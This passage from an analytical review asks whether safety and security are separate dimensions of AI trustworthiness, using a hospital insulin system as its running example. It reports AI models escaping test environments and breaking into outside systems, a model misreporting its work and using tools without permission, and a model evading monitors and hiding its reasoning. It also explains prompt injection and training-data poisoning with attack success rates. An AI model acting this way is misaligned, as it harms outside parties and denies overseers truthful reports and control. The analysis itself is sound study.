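Another, more general reason to keep properties out of trustworthiness is that "trustworthy AI" could become a vague name for any desirable feature of an AI system, as Duenser and Douglas warn. They quote Reinhardt's complaint that writers on AI ethics use trust and trustworthiness as umbrella terms for "everything that would be nice to have". Once the word covers everything good, a nurse who is told that a system is trustworthy no longer learns why to rely on it. It also becomes unclear whether a system must have every desirable feature or only some, and what should happen when two conflict.

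Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in enough detail to classify by ethical principle. Transparency and explainability came up in 108 of them, reliability and safety in 23, and privacy and security in 21. Many papers assumed that explanations build trust, but the existing evidence was mixed, and transparency sometimes reduced trust. For the other principles, including safety and security, they found little evidence about whether or how meeting them affects users' trust, so calling these principles causes of trust is often a guess about what users will do.

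They also consider the main purpose of ethical principles for AI to be reducing harm and telling people enough to decide whether to expose themselves to it. A system can serve that purpose well without anyone trusting it more. Designers therefore have a reason unrelated to trust to make an insulin system safe, and a safety measure can be worthwhile without being part of trustworthiness.

Yet Duenser and Douglas themselves suggest that safety and security could help people form "rational trust", which comes from weighing the likely benefits of relying on someone, and they name safety among the principles that foster trustworthiness. They also stress that people trust a system to do a particular thing. A low rate of overdoses gives a nurse a reason to accept an insulin system's dose unchecked, whereas a low price, though desirable, does not, because an overdose is the harm the nurse exposes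 the patient to by relying on the system.

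## The view that benevolence and integrity do not fit AI and the list must be rebuilt

Software does not obviously want anything, so it is hard to see how it could be benevolent. Some researchers conclude that the 1995 list suits people but not AI. Adding safety and security would leave the unsuitable parts in place, so they replace the list with qualities a machine can have. They judge the machine by itself, whereas Singh and Mayer avoid the problem by counting the organisation behind an AI as part of the trustee.

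### Trust and reliance

The argument starts from a distinction between trust and reliance. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance: to rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. People rely in this sense on seat belts and heating systems. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what this factor is. Annette Baier holds that it is the assumption that the other party acts out of goodwill, while Katherine Hawley identifies it with the other party's commitment.

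The difference becomes clear when something goes wrong. People are disappointed when a light bulb fails, but a friend who reveals their secret betrays them and owes them an apology. If a worn-out glucose meter leads the insulin system to recommend an overdose, the nurse has reason to be disappointed in the system. If the maker knew about the fault and hid it, the nurse has reason to feel betrayed by the maker, but not by the software.

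In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", although he had belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines on it. As Zanotti and colleagues explain the argument, a party is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps its moral obligations to the trustor. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so, according to the argument, calling them either trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like calling a number blue.

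Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, warns that people who call AI trustworthy may assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it, which would weaken accountability and liability. For example, hospital staff might blame "the system" for an overdose and never ask who approved it. Some critics prefer the term "reliable AI", but Freiman expects people to keep using "trustworthy AI".

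Engineers would find "reliable AI" too narrow, since they define reliability and safety separately. The philosophers' sense of reliance is more flexible, because it depends on what someone relies on the system to do. One nurse may rely on the insulin system to recommend a dose, while another may rely on it to recommend a dose that will not cause dangerously low blood sugar, even if an intruder has tampered with the readings. In the second case, safety and security are part of the task, so neither needs its own dimension. As with ability, this works only if someone describes the task in advance.

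### Replies to the objection

Some replies deny that trust requires motives. McKnight and colleagues point out that patients rely mainly on a brain surgeon's skill, because almost every surgeon will try to operate well. They add that people naturally say they trust an email system to deliver their messages. But everyday speech is weak evidence because, as Zanotti and colleagues note, people use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably. The surgeon example works only because patients take the surgeon's good intentions for granted. A nurse who suspects that the insulin system favours its maker's own brand cannot take good intentions for granted.

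Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define trust in medical AI without mentioning motives. Zanotti and colleagues explain that, under this definition, a doctor first relies on the system while learning how well it performs, and trusts it once they rely on it without gathering more information. If the doctor also believes this is justified, Ferrario and colleagues call the trust "reflective". Zanotti and colleagues object that an account based only on performance can hardly distinguish a trustworthy AI from a merely reliable one.

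Durán and Pozzi describe two other kinds of reply, one that ascribes a minimal form of agency to AI and one that directs trust at the people who design and develop it. On Philip Nickel's account, people trust an AI when they give it discretion over certain decisions, and its designers are responsible for whether it meets the moral expectations of the people who trust it.

Benevolence and integrity readily apply to developers. But a hospital that trusts the developers still has to assess their software, since good intentions do not guarantee that it will give correct doses. The hospital can therefore use the old list to judge the developers, but it needs another one for the software.

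Zanotti and colleagues prefer two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, that share a conceptual core. They accept that current AI has no motives, but they keep the word "trustworthy" because designing and using AI involves value judgements that "reliable" does not convey. For example, the designers of an insulin system must decide how many dangerous blood sugar lows to accept in order to prevent dangerous highs. Two systems could carry out their designers' decisions equally reliably but expose patients to very different dangers.

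### Lists for technology and automation

Researchers who survey users need a list of qualities regardless of what philosophers decide. *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) matches the 1995 dimensions with two lists for machines, McKnight and colleagues' list for technology and another for automation. The paper traces the automation list to work by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992. Lee and See developed it further in *Trust in automation* (2004).

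*Mortal vs. Machine* (2025) drops benevolence from its list to compare robots with human workers. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe a questionnaire that includes benevolence but lets people decline to answer. The matches in the last column of the table are approximate.

| 1995 model | McKnight and colleagues | Lee and See | *Mortal vs. Machine* | Malle and Ullman |
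|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Functionality | Performance | Ability | Competent, reliable |
| Integrity | Reliability | Process | Value congruence | Ethical, transparent |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | Purpose | None | Benevolent |

McKnight and colleagues illustrate their approach with a pilot who can hand the controls to a co-pilot or the autopilot. The co-pilot has to be willing to fly the plane, while the autopilot only has to be capable of it. Functionality therefore means having the features a task requires, reliability means working consistently without glitches or downtime, and helpfulness means giving users adequate help, for instance through a help menu.

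These substitutes lose much of the original meaning. Reliability covers the consistency in integrity but not the principles, so a system that leaked patients' records every night could still count as reliable. A help menu is also a poor replacement for goodwill, because an insulin system can have excellent help pages and still favour its maker's brand. McKnight and colleagues put safeguards under structural assurance, so a product's own safety and security could count only as part of its functionality or reliability.

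Lee and See use "reliance" differently from the philosophers. They treat trust as an attitude that guides how far people rely on automation when it is too complex to understand completely, so trust and reliance are not alternatives. Choung and colleagues explain that this trust is based on performance (how well the automation works), process (how consistently it behaves) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose keeps more of the meaning of benevolence than a help menu does, because an insulin system built to sell one brand would rate poorly on purpose.

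Overdoses by the insulin system would count against its performance. Security is harder to classify, because an intruder who takes over the system can give it a purpose that its designers never intended. A nurse who knew only the designers' intentions would still judge its purpose to be good.

Questionnaires can also measure "purpose" without its moral content. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe a 15-item scale on which a system scores well if its makers programmed it specifically for the task. They point out that people can build such a system with unethical intentions.

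Choung and colleagues doubt that a list for ordinary technology fits AI. They argue that AI can learn and make decisions, and that it expresses its designers' values, so the claim that technology has no moral agency may no longer hold. The argument from designers' values is weaker, because a system can express someone else's values without being responsible for them.

Some evidence suggests that the best list depends on the technology. In *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015) studied two technologies, one more human-like than the other. Measures of trust had stronger effects on the outcomes studied when the measures matched how human-like the technology was. A hospital might therefore use McKnight's list for an insulin system that only displays a number, and the 1995 list for one that discusses doses with the nurse. But the study tested how well each list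 predicts users' responses, which may depend as much on a friendly voice as on the quality of the advice.

### The two factors of *Mortal vs. Machine*

*Mortal vs. Machine* proposes ten statements on which people could rate, for example, a human forklift driver and a robotic forklift. Five concern ability, including reliability, and five concern "value congruence", meaning how well the worker's or robot's way of weighing evidence, constraints and goals fits the trustor's values. This includes how much weight speed and safety get, which constraints are absolute, and when one goal may take priority over another. In one example, a drug-dispensing robot on a children's ward gives the right doses, but nurses override it because its route planning puts speed before quiet and wakes the children.

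Renaming integrity "value congruence" changes the model less than the name suggests. Integrity in the 1995 model already depended on the trustor's values, and four of the five statements on value congruence come from that model's integrity questionnaire. *Mortal vs. Machine* removes the moral language because robotic arms and routing algorithms do not lie or break promises.

*Mortal vs. Machine* drops benevolence from the list entirely, arguing that current robots cannot have genuine goodwill and that people struggle to answer questions about it. It accepts that politeness and eye contact make robots seem warmer, but attributes this to what people infer about the designers. Researchers can still add statements on benevolence where they need them.

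Part of the evidence comes from *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law et al., 2021), which let people mark statements about robots as not applicable. Twenty-one people rated the moral qualities of a robot that did not look human, and on average they marked about a third of the statements as inapplicable to robots in general. Almost half of the participants rejected "principled", and about 43% rejected "truthful" and "benevolent". *Mortal vs. Machine* describes this result too broadly when it reports that respondents rejected nearly half of the statements on benevolence. Because "principled" and "truthful" describe integrity, the participants' answers give no reason to drop benevolence while keeping a version of integrity.

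In a second study by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 32 people read about the same robot guiding them during a fire alarm. Another 30 read about a humanoid robot that promised not to immobilise their spaceship in a computer game, then broke the promise and apologised. On average, the first group marked 19% of the moral statements as inapplicable to robots in general, and the second group marked 4%. Both the robot and the story differed between the groups, so the study cannot show which made the difference. But people's views about "robots in general" depended on the example they had read. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues therefore recommend keeping moral statements and letting people opt out, which is the reverse of what *Mortal vs. Machine* does with benevolence.

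*Mortal vs. Machine* divides safety between its two factors, placing physical signs of safety under ability and the priority of safety over speed under value congruence. None of the ten core statements mentions harm or attack. Optional additions include a statement about putting patient safety before speed for healthcare and one about students' privacy for education.

Value congruence also depends on whose values the system is compared with. A hurried nurse who puts speed before safety could give an unsafe insulin system a high score, although the patient would bear the harm. The model is a proposal, since *Mortal vs. Machine* presents no new data and the ten statements have not yet been fully validated.

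### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

Malle and Ullman's questionnaire lets respondents decide whether moral words apply. For each short description, such as "skilled" or "principled", they can answer "Does Not Fit" instead of giving a rating. Malle and Ullman report that people choose this answer more often for simpler robots, especially when the word is a moral one. The option lets researchers measure the philosophers' objection for each machine, though it measures only whether people think the words apply.

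Without an option to mark a word as not applicable, people have to find other ways to answer. Some of Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' participants rated a robot as honest because they thought it could not lie. Others seem to have used the middle of the scale to mean that a word did not apply. Average scores hardly changed when people could opt out, but one nurse may still give a high honesty score to mean that a system is incapable of lying, while another means that it tells the truth.

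Malle and Ullman began by asking people to place 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness between "capacity trust" (trust that an agent can complete a task) and "personal trust" (trust that it "will not place you at risk"). They expected two groups of words but found four, which *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) named reliable, capable, ethical and sincere.

In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 words into their own groups and named each group. Many chose names such as "caring" and "kind", so Malle and Ullman added benevolence to the questionnaire in 2020, bringing it to 20 items.

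In another study, Ullman gave people new information about a robot or a person. Each of the five scores changed when the information concerned the quality it measured. For example, information about kindness changed ratings of benevolence more than the other four ratings. This supports keeping benevolence in questionnaires about robots, although ratings of the moral qualities often rise and fall together.

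The definition of personal trust comes close to safety, but the finished questionnaire does not measure safety directly. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the 16 items of the first version, and none mentions safety or security. A nurse who considered the insulin system capable and ethical but feared hackers would have nowhere to record that fear. Sorting words can reveal a safety dimension only if some of the words are about safety. Researchers could repeat Ullman's last study with information about accidents and attacks to see whether the existing scores capture people's reactions.

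### Which dimensions apply to AI

People may judge an AI's morals even if it has none. Everett and colleagues cite research in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They conclude from their review of the evidence that trust in AI rests on both performance and morality. What they call moral trust requires only that people treat the AI as a moral agent, not that it has real benevolence, integrity or honesty. For example, autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they consider the weapons less moral.

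The relative importance of performance and morality to trust varies between AI systems. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but mattered relatively more for algorithms and self-driving cars than for social robots and chatbots. In a study of 20 systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for killer drones. A hospital could not assume that an insulin system would follow either pattern, because it combines a routine calculation with a risk of death.

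Everett and colleagues treat an AI's potential to do harm as part of what people assess when deciding whether to trust it morally. This groups safety with morality, whereas *Mortal vs. Machine* groups physical signs of safety with ability. Neither grouping fits every accident. A weak motor that makes a robot fall on someone is not a moral failing, while a robot that pushes people aside to save time has a problem with its priorities rather than its skill.

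Shortening a questionnaire can also remove safety from it. Everett and colleagues describe a 40-item scale that asks how often a robot will "protect people". The 14-item version, which Chita-Tegmark and colleagues used, has no such question.

Metzinger's objection concerns what AI systems are, so evidence about what people infer about them cannot answer it. Everett and colleagues accept that the philosophers may be right about what AI systems are. They defend moral trust as a description of people's psychology, so it belongs to perceived trustworthiness.

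There is good reason to keep integrity on the list for AI systems that report on what they have done, because integrity includes honesty about one's own performance. Suppose a model does worse work on some tasks than it could, without saying so. A list of only functionality and reliability would not distinguish this from openly poor work, but a list that included integrity would. Someone can compare the model's work with its account of that work without first deciding whether it has motives. This argument does not establish that AI systems have goodwill, and it hardly applies to a simple dose calculator, which displays a number and gives no account of its work.

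## Whether an able, honest and well-meaning system can still be unsafe or insecure

Safety and security are new dimensions of trustworthiness only if they can vary while ability, integrity and benevolence stay fixed. For example, two insulin systems would have to be equally able, honest and well-meaning, but one more dangerous or easier to hijack than the other. Five hypothetical cases test whether such a pair exists.

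Two rules make the test demanding. First, the trustee is the software together with its maker and the hospital, as Singh and Mayer propose, so negligence by any of them counts under the three dimensions. Second, the hospital describes the task in advance as recommending doses that keep patients' blood glucose in range without dangerous lows. Both rules make it easier to defend the three dimensions against adding a new one, so a pair that still passes the test would be strong evidence for the new dimension.

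### An input nobody tested

British hospitals measure blood glucose in millimoles per litre and American hospitals use milligrams per decilitre, so a healthy level is about 5 in Britain and about 90 in the United States. Suppose a British hospital admits an American tourist whose record gives a glucose reading of 90 without a unit. One insulin system treats the reading as impossibly high and flags it for the nurse to check. Another accepts it and recommends a massive overdose. The two systems had scored the same on every earlier test, but nobody had tested either on a record with a missing unit.

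Supporters of a separate safety dimension would say that the two systems are equally able but only one is safe. Opponents would answer that equal scores do not prove equal ability, and that the system that recommended the overdose was always worse at dosing insulin. The opponents have the better argument, because recognising an impossible reading is a skill covered by the hospital's description of the task.

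Their answer is harder to defend when a system avoids harm by refusing requests. In an invented example, a cautious system declines to recommend a dose in 100 of 10,000 requests and causes no overdoses, while a bolder system always recommends a dose and causes one fatal overdose. Someone who counts every failure equally will find the bolder system far more able. To rate the cautious system as more able, a defender has to count one death as worse than 100 refusals. Almost everyone would, but that is a judgement about harm rather than skill. Safety can therefore be treated as part of ability only if the measure of ability gives serious harm enough weight.

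### A correct dose that does harm

Suppose a patient takes a new drug that, unknown to anyone, greatly strengthens the effect of insulin. An AI system recommends the insulin dose that every textbook supports, and the patient falls into a coma. Those who think an able, honest and well-meaning system can still be unsafe can point out that this system was able and its makers were honest and caring, yet it caused harm by accident.

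A specialist would have recommended the same dose, so defenders would struggle to blame the accident on a lack of ability. A better answer is that the accident was part of the situation, like the farmer's rain. The comparison that Wisniewski and colleagues recommend gives the same result, because the patient would have fared no better with a doctor's dose. Legal liability often works in a similar way. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes models of negligence in which liability depends on whether a party caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. The insulin system meets only the first condition, because nobody could have foreseen the coma it caused.

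However, one accident does not show whether one system is safer than another. A system that notices a patient's glucose falling unusually fast and warns the nurse will limit the harm from unknown interactions, but noticing this is part of its ability. Two systems can differ in safety alone only by luck. Suppose that two equally able, honest and well-meaning systems prefer different types of insulin for equally sound reasons, and the new drug interacts with only one type. One system is then safer, but no assessor can detect the difference before a patient comes to harm, so a safety score would not have helped the hospital choose. Once doctors know about the interaction, a system that fails to allow for it lacks ability, and one that hides it lacks integrity.

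### Harm to a third party

An insulin system that also orders supplies might reserve the hospital's last fast-acting insulin for its own ward, leaving none for a child in the emergency department. The ward nurse has no complaint, because the system doses well, reports honestly and looks after the nurse's patients. In the 1995 model, benevolence is goodwill towards the trustor, so supporters can argue that it does not cover a child who never relied on the system.

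AI models have already affected outsiders in this way. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how, during tests, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had begun its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A test of hacking skill alone might have given all these models a high score.

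Defenders can reply that Singh and Singh count everyone a system affects as a trustor, so the child can find the system lacking in benevolence. Defenders can also say that hoarding medicine and breaking into other people's computers violate principles most trustors accept, and so show a lack of integrity.

The appeal to integrity fails if the trustor does not mind harm to others. Robbers can completely trust a getaway driver who is skilled, loyal and honest with them, even though the driver endangers everyone else on the road. The appeal to benevolence still works, because pedestrians would rate the driver's goodwill very low, but it requires an assessor to consider everyone the system might affect. A safety score that counted harm to anyone would be simpler to use, which is a practical reason to have one even if it measures no new quality.

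### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

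OpenAI described this as a safety problem, but in the terms of the 1995 model it looks like a lack of integrity, because most users would expect an AI system to follow the principles of telling them the truth and staying within the limits they set. A system can also overstep those limits because it lacks ability, as when an insulin system changes a pump's settings after misreading the nurse's instructions. If its records show that it identified the limit and went ahead anyway, the problem is a lack of integrity.

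OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. So ability rose with each release, while honesty and respect for limits first improved and then declined. This fits the 1995 trust model, in which ability and integrity can vary independently, and a safety dimension would add little to the explanation.

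GPT-6 Astra also provides a better argument for such a dimension, because it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Of two equally honest systems, the one whose mistakes are harder for people to catch would be more dangerous. Defenders can still count this as a difference in ability, since a hospital that cannot monitor its insulin system is less able to prevent overdoses, but only because the hospital is part of the trustee.

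### Safety in the absence of an attacker

When no attacker is involved, a separate safety dimension would add nothing to ability, integrity and benevolence. Harm from an insulin system, for example, then has three possible explanations. If the system, its maker and the hospital could not have prevented the harm but others could have, they lacked ability. If they could have prevented it and did not, they lacked integrity or benevolence. If nobody could have foreseen it, the harm was bad luck.

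Designers' choices between dangerous highs and lows are not an exception, even though two systems can carry out different policies equally well. If one policy does more harm overall, the system that follows it is worse at keeping patients well. If the two policies do equal harm, neither system is safer.

If assessments of a system's ability, honesty and intentions account for serious harm and for everyone the system affects, safety does not vary independently of those qualities in a way an assessor could use. But many assessments will not account for these things. A hospital that measures ability by average accuracy, for example, still needs a separate safety test, even though safety is not a separate quality.

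### Corrupted training data

Suppose an attacker alters an insulin system's training records so that it recommends too much insulin for patients with one rare condition. Its recommendations for everyone else are correct, and it passes the hospital's tests. Supporters of a security dimension would say that a skilled, honest and caring maker has produced a system that harms patients as the attacker intended. Opponents would say that the system gets some patients' doses wrong and that its maker failed to protect the data, both of which show a lack of ability. Liao and Sundar also place robustness against this kind of attack under ability.

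Suppose a clerk had made the same changes by mistake. The system would have learned the same thing and recommended the same doses. In this case, an accident could have caused every fault that the attack caused in the finished system, so the defenders are right about the system itself.

The attacker's intent matters more when judging the maker. Spot checks that find a clerk's random mistakes may miss changes that an attacker designed to pass them, just as Alice's checksum fails against Eve. A maker that is good at catching mistakes can still be poor at catching sabotage, so the hospital has reason to ask about each.

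### Hidden instructions

In prompt injection, an attacker uses text to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as a command. According to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied a large public competition in such attacks, AI agents are increasingly exposed to them. These agents carry out tasks on their own, and they increasingly process emails, documents and code from outside sources in settings where mistakes have serious consequences.

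Suppose the insulin system reads referral letters, and one letter contains a hidden instruction to recommend a different dose. The system worked well before it read the letter and will work well for the next patient. Supporters would say that the system's skill and its makers' honesty and goodwill have not changed, yet it recommends the dose the attacker wanted. Defenders would compare the system to a doctor who obeys any order slipped into a letter, and would say that such a doctor is gullible and therefore lacks judgement.

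The comparison with the clerk favours the supporters here. Clerks often make mistakes in records, but they hardly ever accidentally write a command to change a dose. A system could therefore dose correctly for years in ordinary use without its record showing that it would obey the first such command an attacker wrote.

Developers measure the weakness by attacking their own models. The GPT-5.6 rates in the table below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rates for the older GPT-5.1 come from OpenAI, which compared human testers with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built to find weaknesses.

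| Model attacked | Type of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Instructions sent directly in chat | About 0.05% of attacks succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 | Instructions hidden in content that agents process | 2.94% to 3.77% of attacks succeeded |
| GPT-5.1 | Hidden instructions from human testers | Success in 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.1 | Hidden instructions from GPT-Red | Success in 84% of scenarios |

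These percentages are not all comparable, because an attacker may try many times in a single scenario. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. This passes 50% at 23 attempts and reaches about 95% at 100. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and a trick that fails once may fail every time, but a low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over many attempts.

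Developers also report different measures. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published attack success rates for four types of agent. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 did not show how rates changed with repeated attempts, and Google's report on Gemini 3 gave only improvements over earlier models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, so current rates may be lower than those in the table. All of these figures come from tests, so they do not show how often attackers redirect agents in everyday use, where most documents contain no attack.

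### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's account, reported in Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the attackers had compromised engineers' computers for months and used an internal AI tool to reach the systems that controlled Binance's wallets. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers had also used a tampered software download and a fake recruitment process.

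Making an AI tool better at its job would not protect it from hijacking, and could make it more useful to an attacker. This makes it hard to classify security as a kind of ability. Skill normally makes a system more trustworthy, but an attacker who controls the system can use that skill against the people who rely on it.

Honesty and goodwill do not keep attackers out either. EconoTimes reports that, according to Binance, 98% of the affected assets had been replenished by October 31. A customer might count this in favour of the company's integrity or benevolence and still doubt its security. Those who treat security as part of ability can correctly reply that Binance lacked the ability to keep thieves out, but this is a different ability from running an exchange well.

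### The argument from attackers

The strongest argument for a security dimension is that ability, integrity and benevolence describe the trustee's own skill and character, but an attacker can take control of what the trustee does. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Jeep Cherokee that hackers broke into remotely in 2015 while someone was driving it. The car did not verify the source of new code, so an attacker could reprogram a chip and send instructions to the steering and brakes, however well those parts worked.

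An assessor who looks only at the system's own mistakes could miss most of the danger, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the insulin system's own mistakes lead to a dangerous dose once in 10,000 cases. Suppose also that one referral letter in 100 contains an attack, 3% of attacks succeed and every success leads to a dangerous dose. Attacks then add 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, or three dangerous doses in 10,000 cases. Even if the maker eliminated all the system's own mistakes, about three quarters of the danger would remain.

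Defenders of the 1995 model reply that people have the same weakness. Criminals bribe, deceive, coerce and impersonate people, yet the model describes people without a security dimension. The Binance attackers, for example, also fooled people, using a fake recruitment process. A nurse who refuses a bribe shows integrity, and one who recognises a forged letter shows ability. A system that ignores hidden instructions could likewise count as able.

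This reply works well for bribery and deception, because the attacker has to overcome the trustee's own principles or judgement. It also fits some attacks on machines. Neupane and colleagues describe how researchers in 2020 made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour by subtly altering a speed limit sign. A car that was better at reading signs would not have made the mistake.

Coercion fits less well, because a nurse who gives a wrong dose at gunpoint may be highly skilled and principled. Some of the liability models that Mo and colleagues describe allow for this by making a party responsible only if it had "a free and voluntary choice".

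Impersonation is the hardest case for the defenders. If a criminal steals a nurse's uniform and badge and injects a patient, the patient's beliefs about the nurse may all be true, but the nurse didn't give the injection. Preventing this is mostly the hospital's job, so the defenders' reply covers impersonation only if the trustee includes the hospital as well as the nurse.

The Jeep hack resembles impersonation, since the attacker's code replaced the maker's. Prompt injection is closer to deception, because the model itself reads the attacker's text and responds badly. The argument for treating security as a separate dimension is therefore stronger for takeovers like the Jeep hack than for prompt injection, although prompt injection has received more attention in recent tests of AI agents.

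### Copies, updates and scale

One software flaw can affect every copy of a system. After the Jeep hack, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Someone who finds a flaw in an insulin system may be able to use it in every hospital that runs the same software, whereas bribing a nurse gains the help of only one person. Copies are also poor at checking each other. A second copy is likely to follow the same hidden instruction as the first, so it may miss a mistake that a second nurse might notice.

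Remote updates make a system's good record less informative about its future behaviour. A nurse who has given safe doses for ten years will probably be much the same person tomorrow, but an insulin system's software can be replaced overnight by its maker or by an attacker who gains control of the updates. Updates also let the maker repair every copy quickly, whereas a hospital can't make all its gullible staff harder to deceive in one night.

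Automation also makes attacks easier. GPT-Red, which OpenAI built to improve its models' defences, found successful attacks in far more scenarios than human testers did. Criminals could build something similar. Roberts (2026) predicts in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that AI will soon accelerate attacks like the one on Binance.

These differences are matters of degree. One forged email can fool a whole department, and new management can quickly change an organisation. The size of the possible loss is part of perceived risk rather than trustworthiness, so scale makes security more important without making it a new dimension. But colleagues can usually assume that the person whose character they have come to know is still the one acting, and copies and updates weaken that assumption for AI systems.

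### Security as a condition for the other three

Some classifications already treat control as a separate category. Mo and colleagues require a trustworthy agent to be dependable, controllable and "alignable". They link capability to dependability, data and permissions to controllability, and values and goals to alignability. This separates what an agent can do from who controls it, as the argument from attackers requires. However, controllability is broader than security, and the scheme mixes actual with perceived trustworthiness. For example, it treats an agent's name as contributing to its dependability, although a memorable name does not make an insulin system's doses more accurate.

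Developers also test resistance to prompt injection separately from honesty, but they don't all classify it the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts it under robustness and deception under alignment. Anthropic's report on its latest models puts prompt injection under "agentic safety", according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Security has a stronger case than safety for being a separate dimension of trustworthiness. Two insulin systems can be equal in dosing skill, honesty and goodwill while one is much easier to hijack, and testers can detect the difference before anyone is harmed. Those who think ability, honesty and goodwill are enough could count resistance to attack as part of ability. But the two skills affect patients differently, because resistance to attack protects them, whereas dosing skill helps them only while the hospital controls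 the system.

It is more accurate to treat security as a condition for the other three, because ability, integrity and benevolence predict what a system will do only while nobody else has taken control of it. The insulin system also depends on electricity, but security counts as a dimension of trustworthiness and a power supply doesn't, because a loss of security can go unnoticed. A nurse notices a power cut and switches to the paper protocol. A hijacked system may look the same as before, so the nurse may go on trusting it because of qualities that no longer determine the dose.

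## Whether people judge safety and security separately: the questionnaire evidence

A security team can measure how easily an intruder could hijack an insulin system, but nurses may not form a separate opinion of its security. Perceived trustworthiness may have fewer parts than actual trustworthiness, or different ones. Researchers have looked for these parts by applying factor analysis to several recent questionnaires about AI, but few of the questionnaires include enough questions about accidents or attacks to show whether people judge safety and security separately.

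### How factor analysis works

Suppose several hundred nurses rate six statements about the insulin system. Three are about its ability, such as "its doses suit most patients", and three are about its safety, such as "it will not cause a dangerous overdose". Factor analysis explains the ratings by a few judgements that are not observed directly, called factors. A nurse's rating of each statement depends partly on a factor and partly on things that affect only that rating, such as a misread word.

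If a statement has a loading of 0.8 on its factor, the factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the answers. Two statements that reflect the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they reflect different factors, this product has to be multiplied by the correlation between the factors. With loadings of 0.8 for all six statements, the expected correlations are:

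| Correlation between the ability and safety factors | Two statements about ability | One about ability and one about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

In the top row, a nurse's answer about ability poorly predicts their answers about safety, but in the bottom row it predicts them almost as well as it predicts their other answers about ability. The two factors in the bottom row share 0.97² = 94% of their variation, so a separate safety score would add almost no information for the hospital. Researchers usually treat factors this closely related as one.

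In an exploratory analysis, researchers let the groups emerge from the answers and decide how many to keep, often by checking which factors are stronger than those found in random data. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify the groups in advance and test how well this model reproduces the correlations, preferably with new people. They commonly report three measures of fit:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model does than one in which no statements are correlated. A perfect score is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95.
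- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity. Lower is better, and many researchers want less than about 0.07 or 0.08.
- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the predicted and actual correlations. Researchers usually want less than 0.08.

Good fit shows that a grouping of statements matches the pattern of answers, but not what produced that pattern. If all the safety statements are alarming and all the ability statements are flattering, a two-factor model may fit well only because of this difference in wording.

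### Questionnaires that leave out safety

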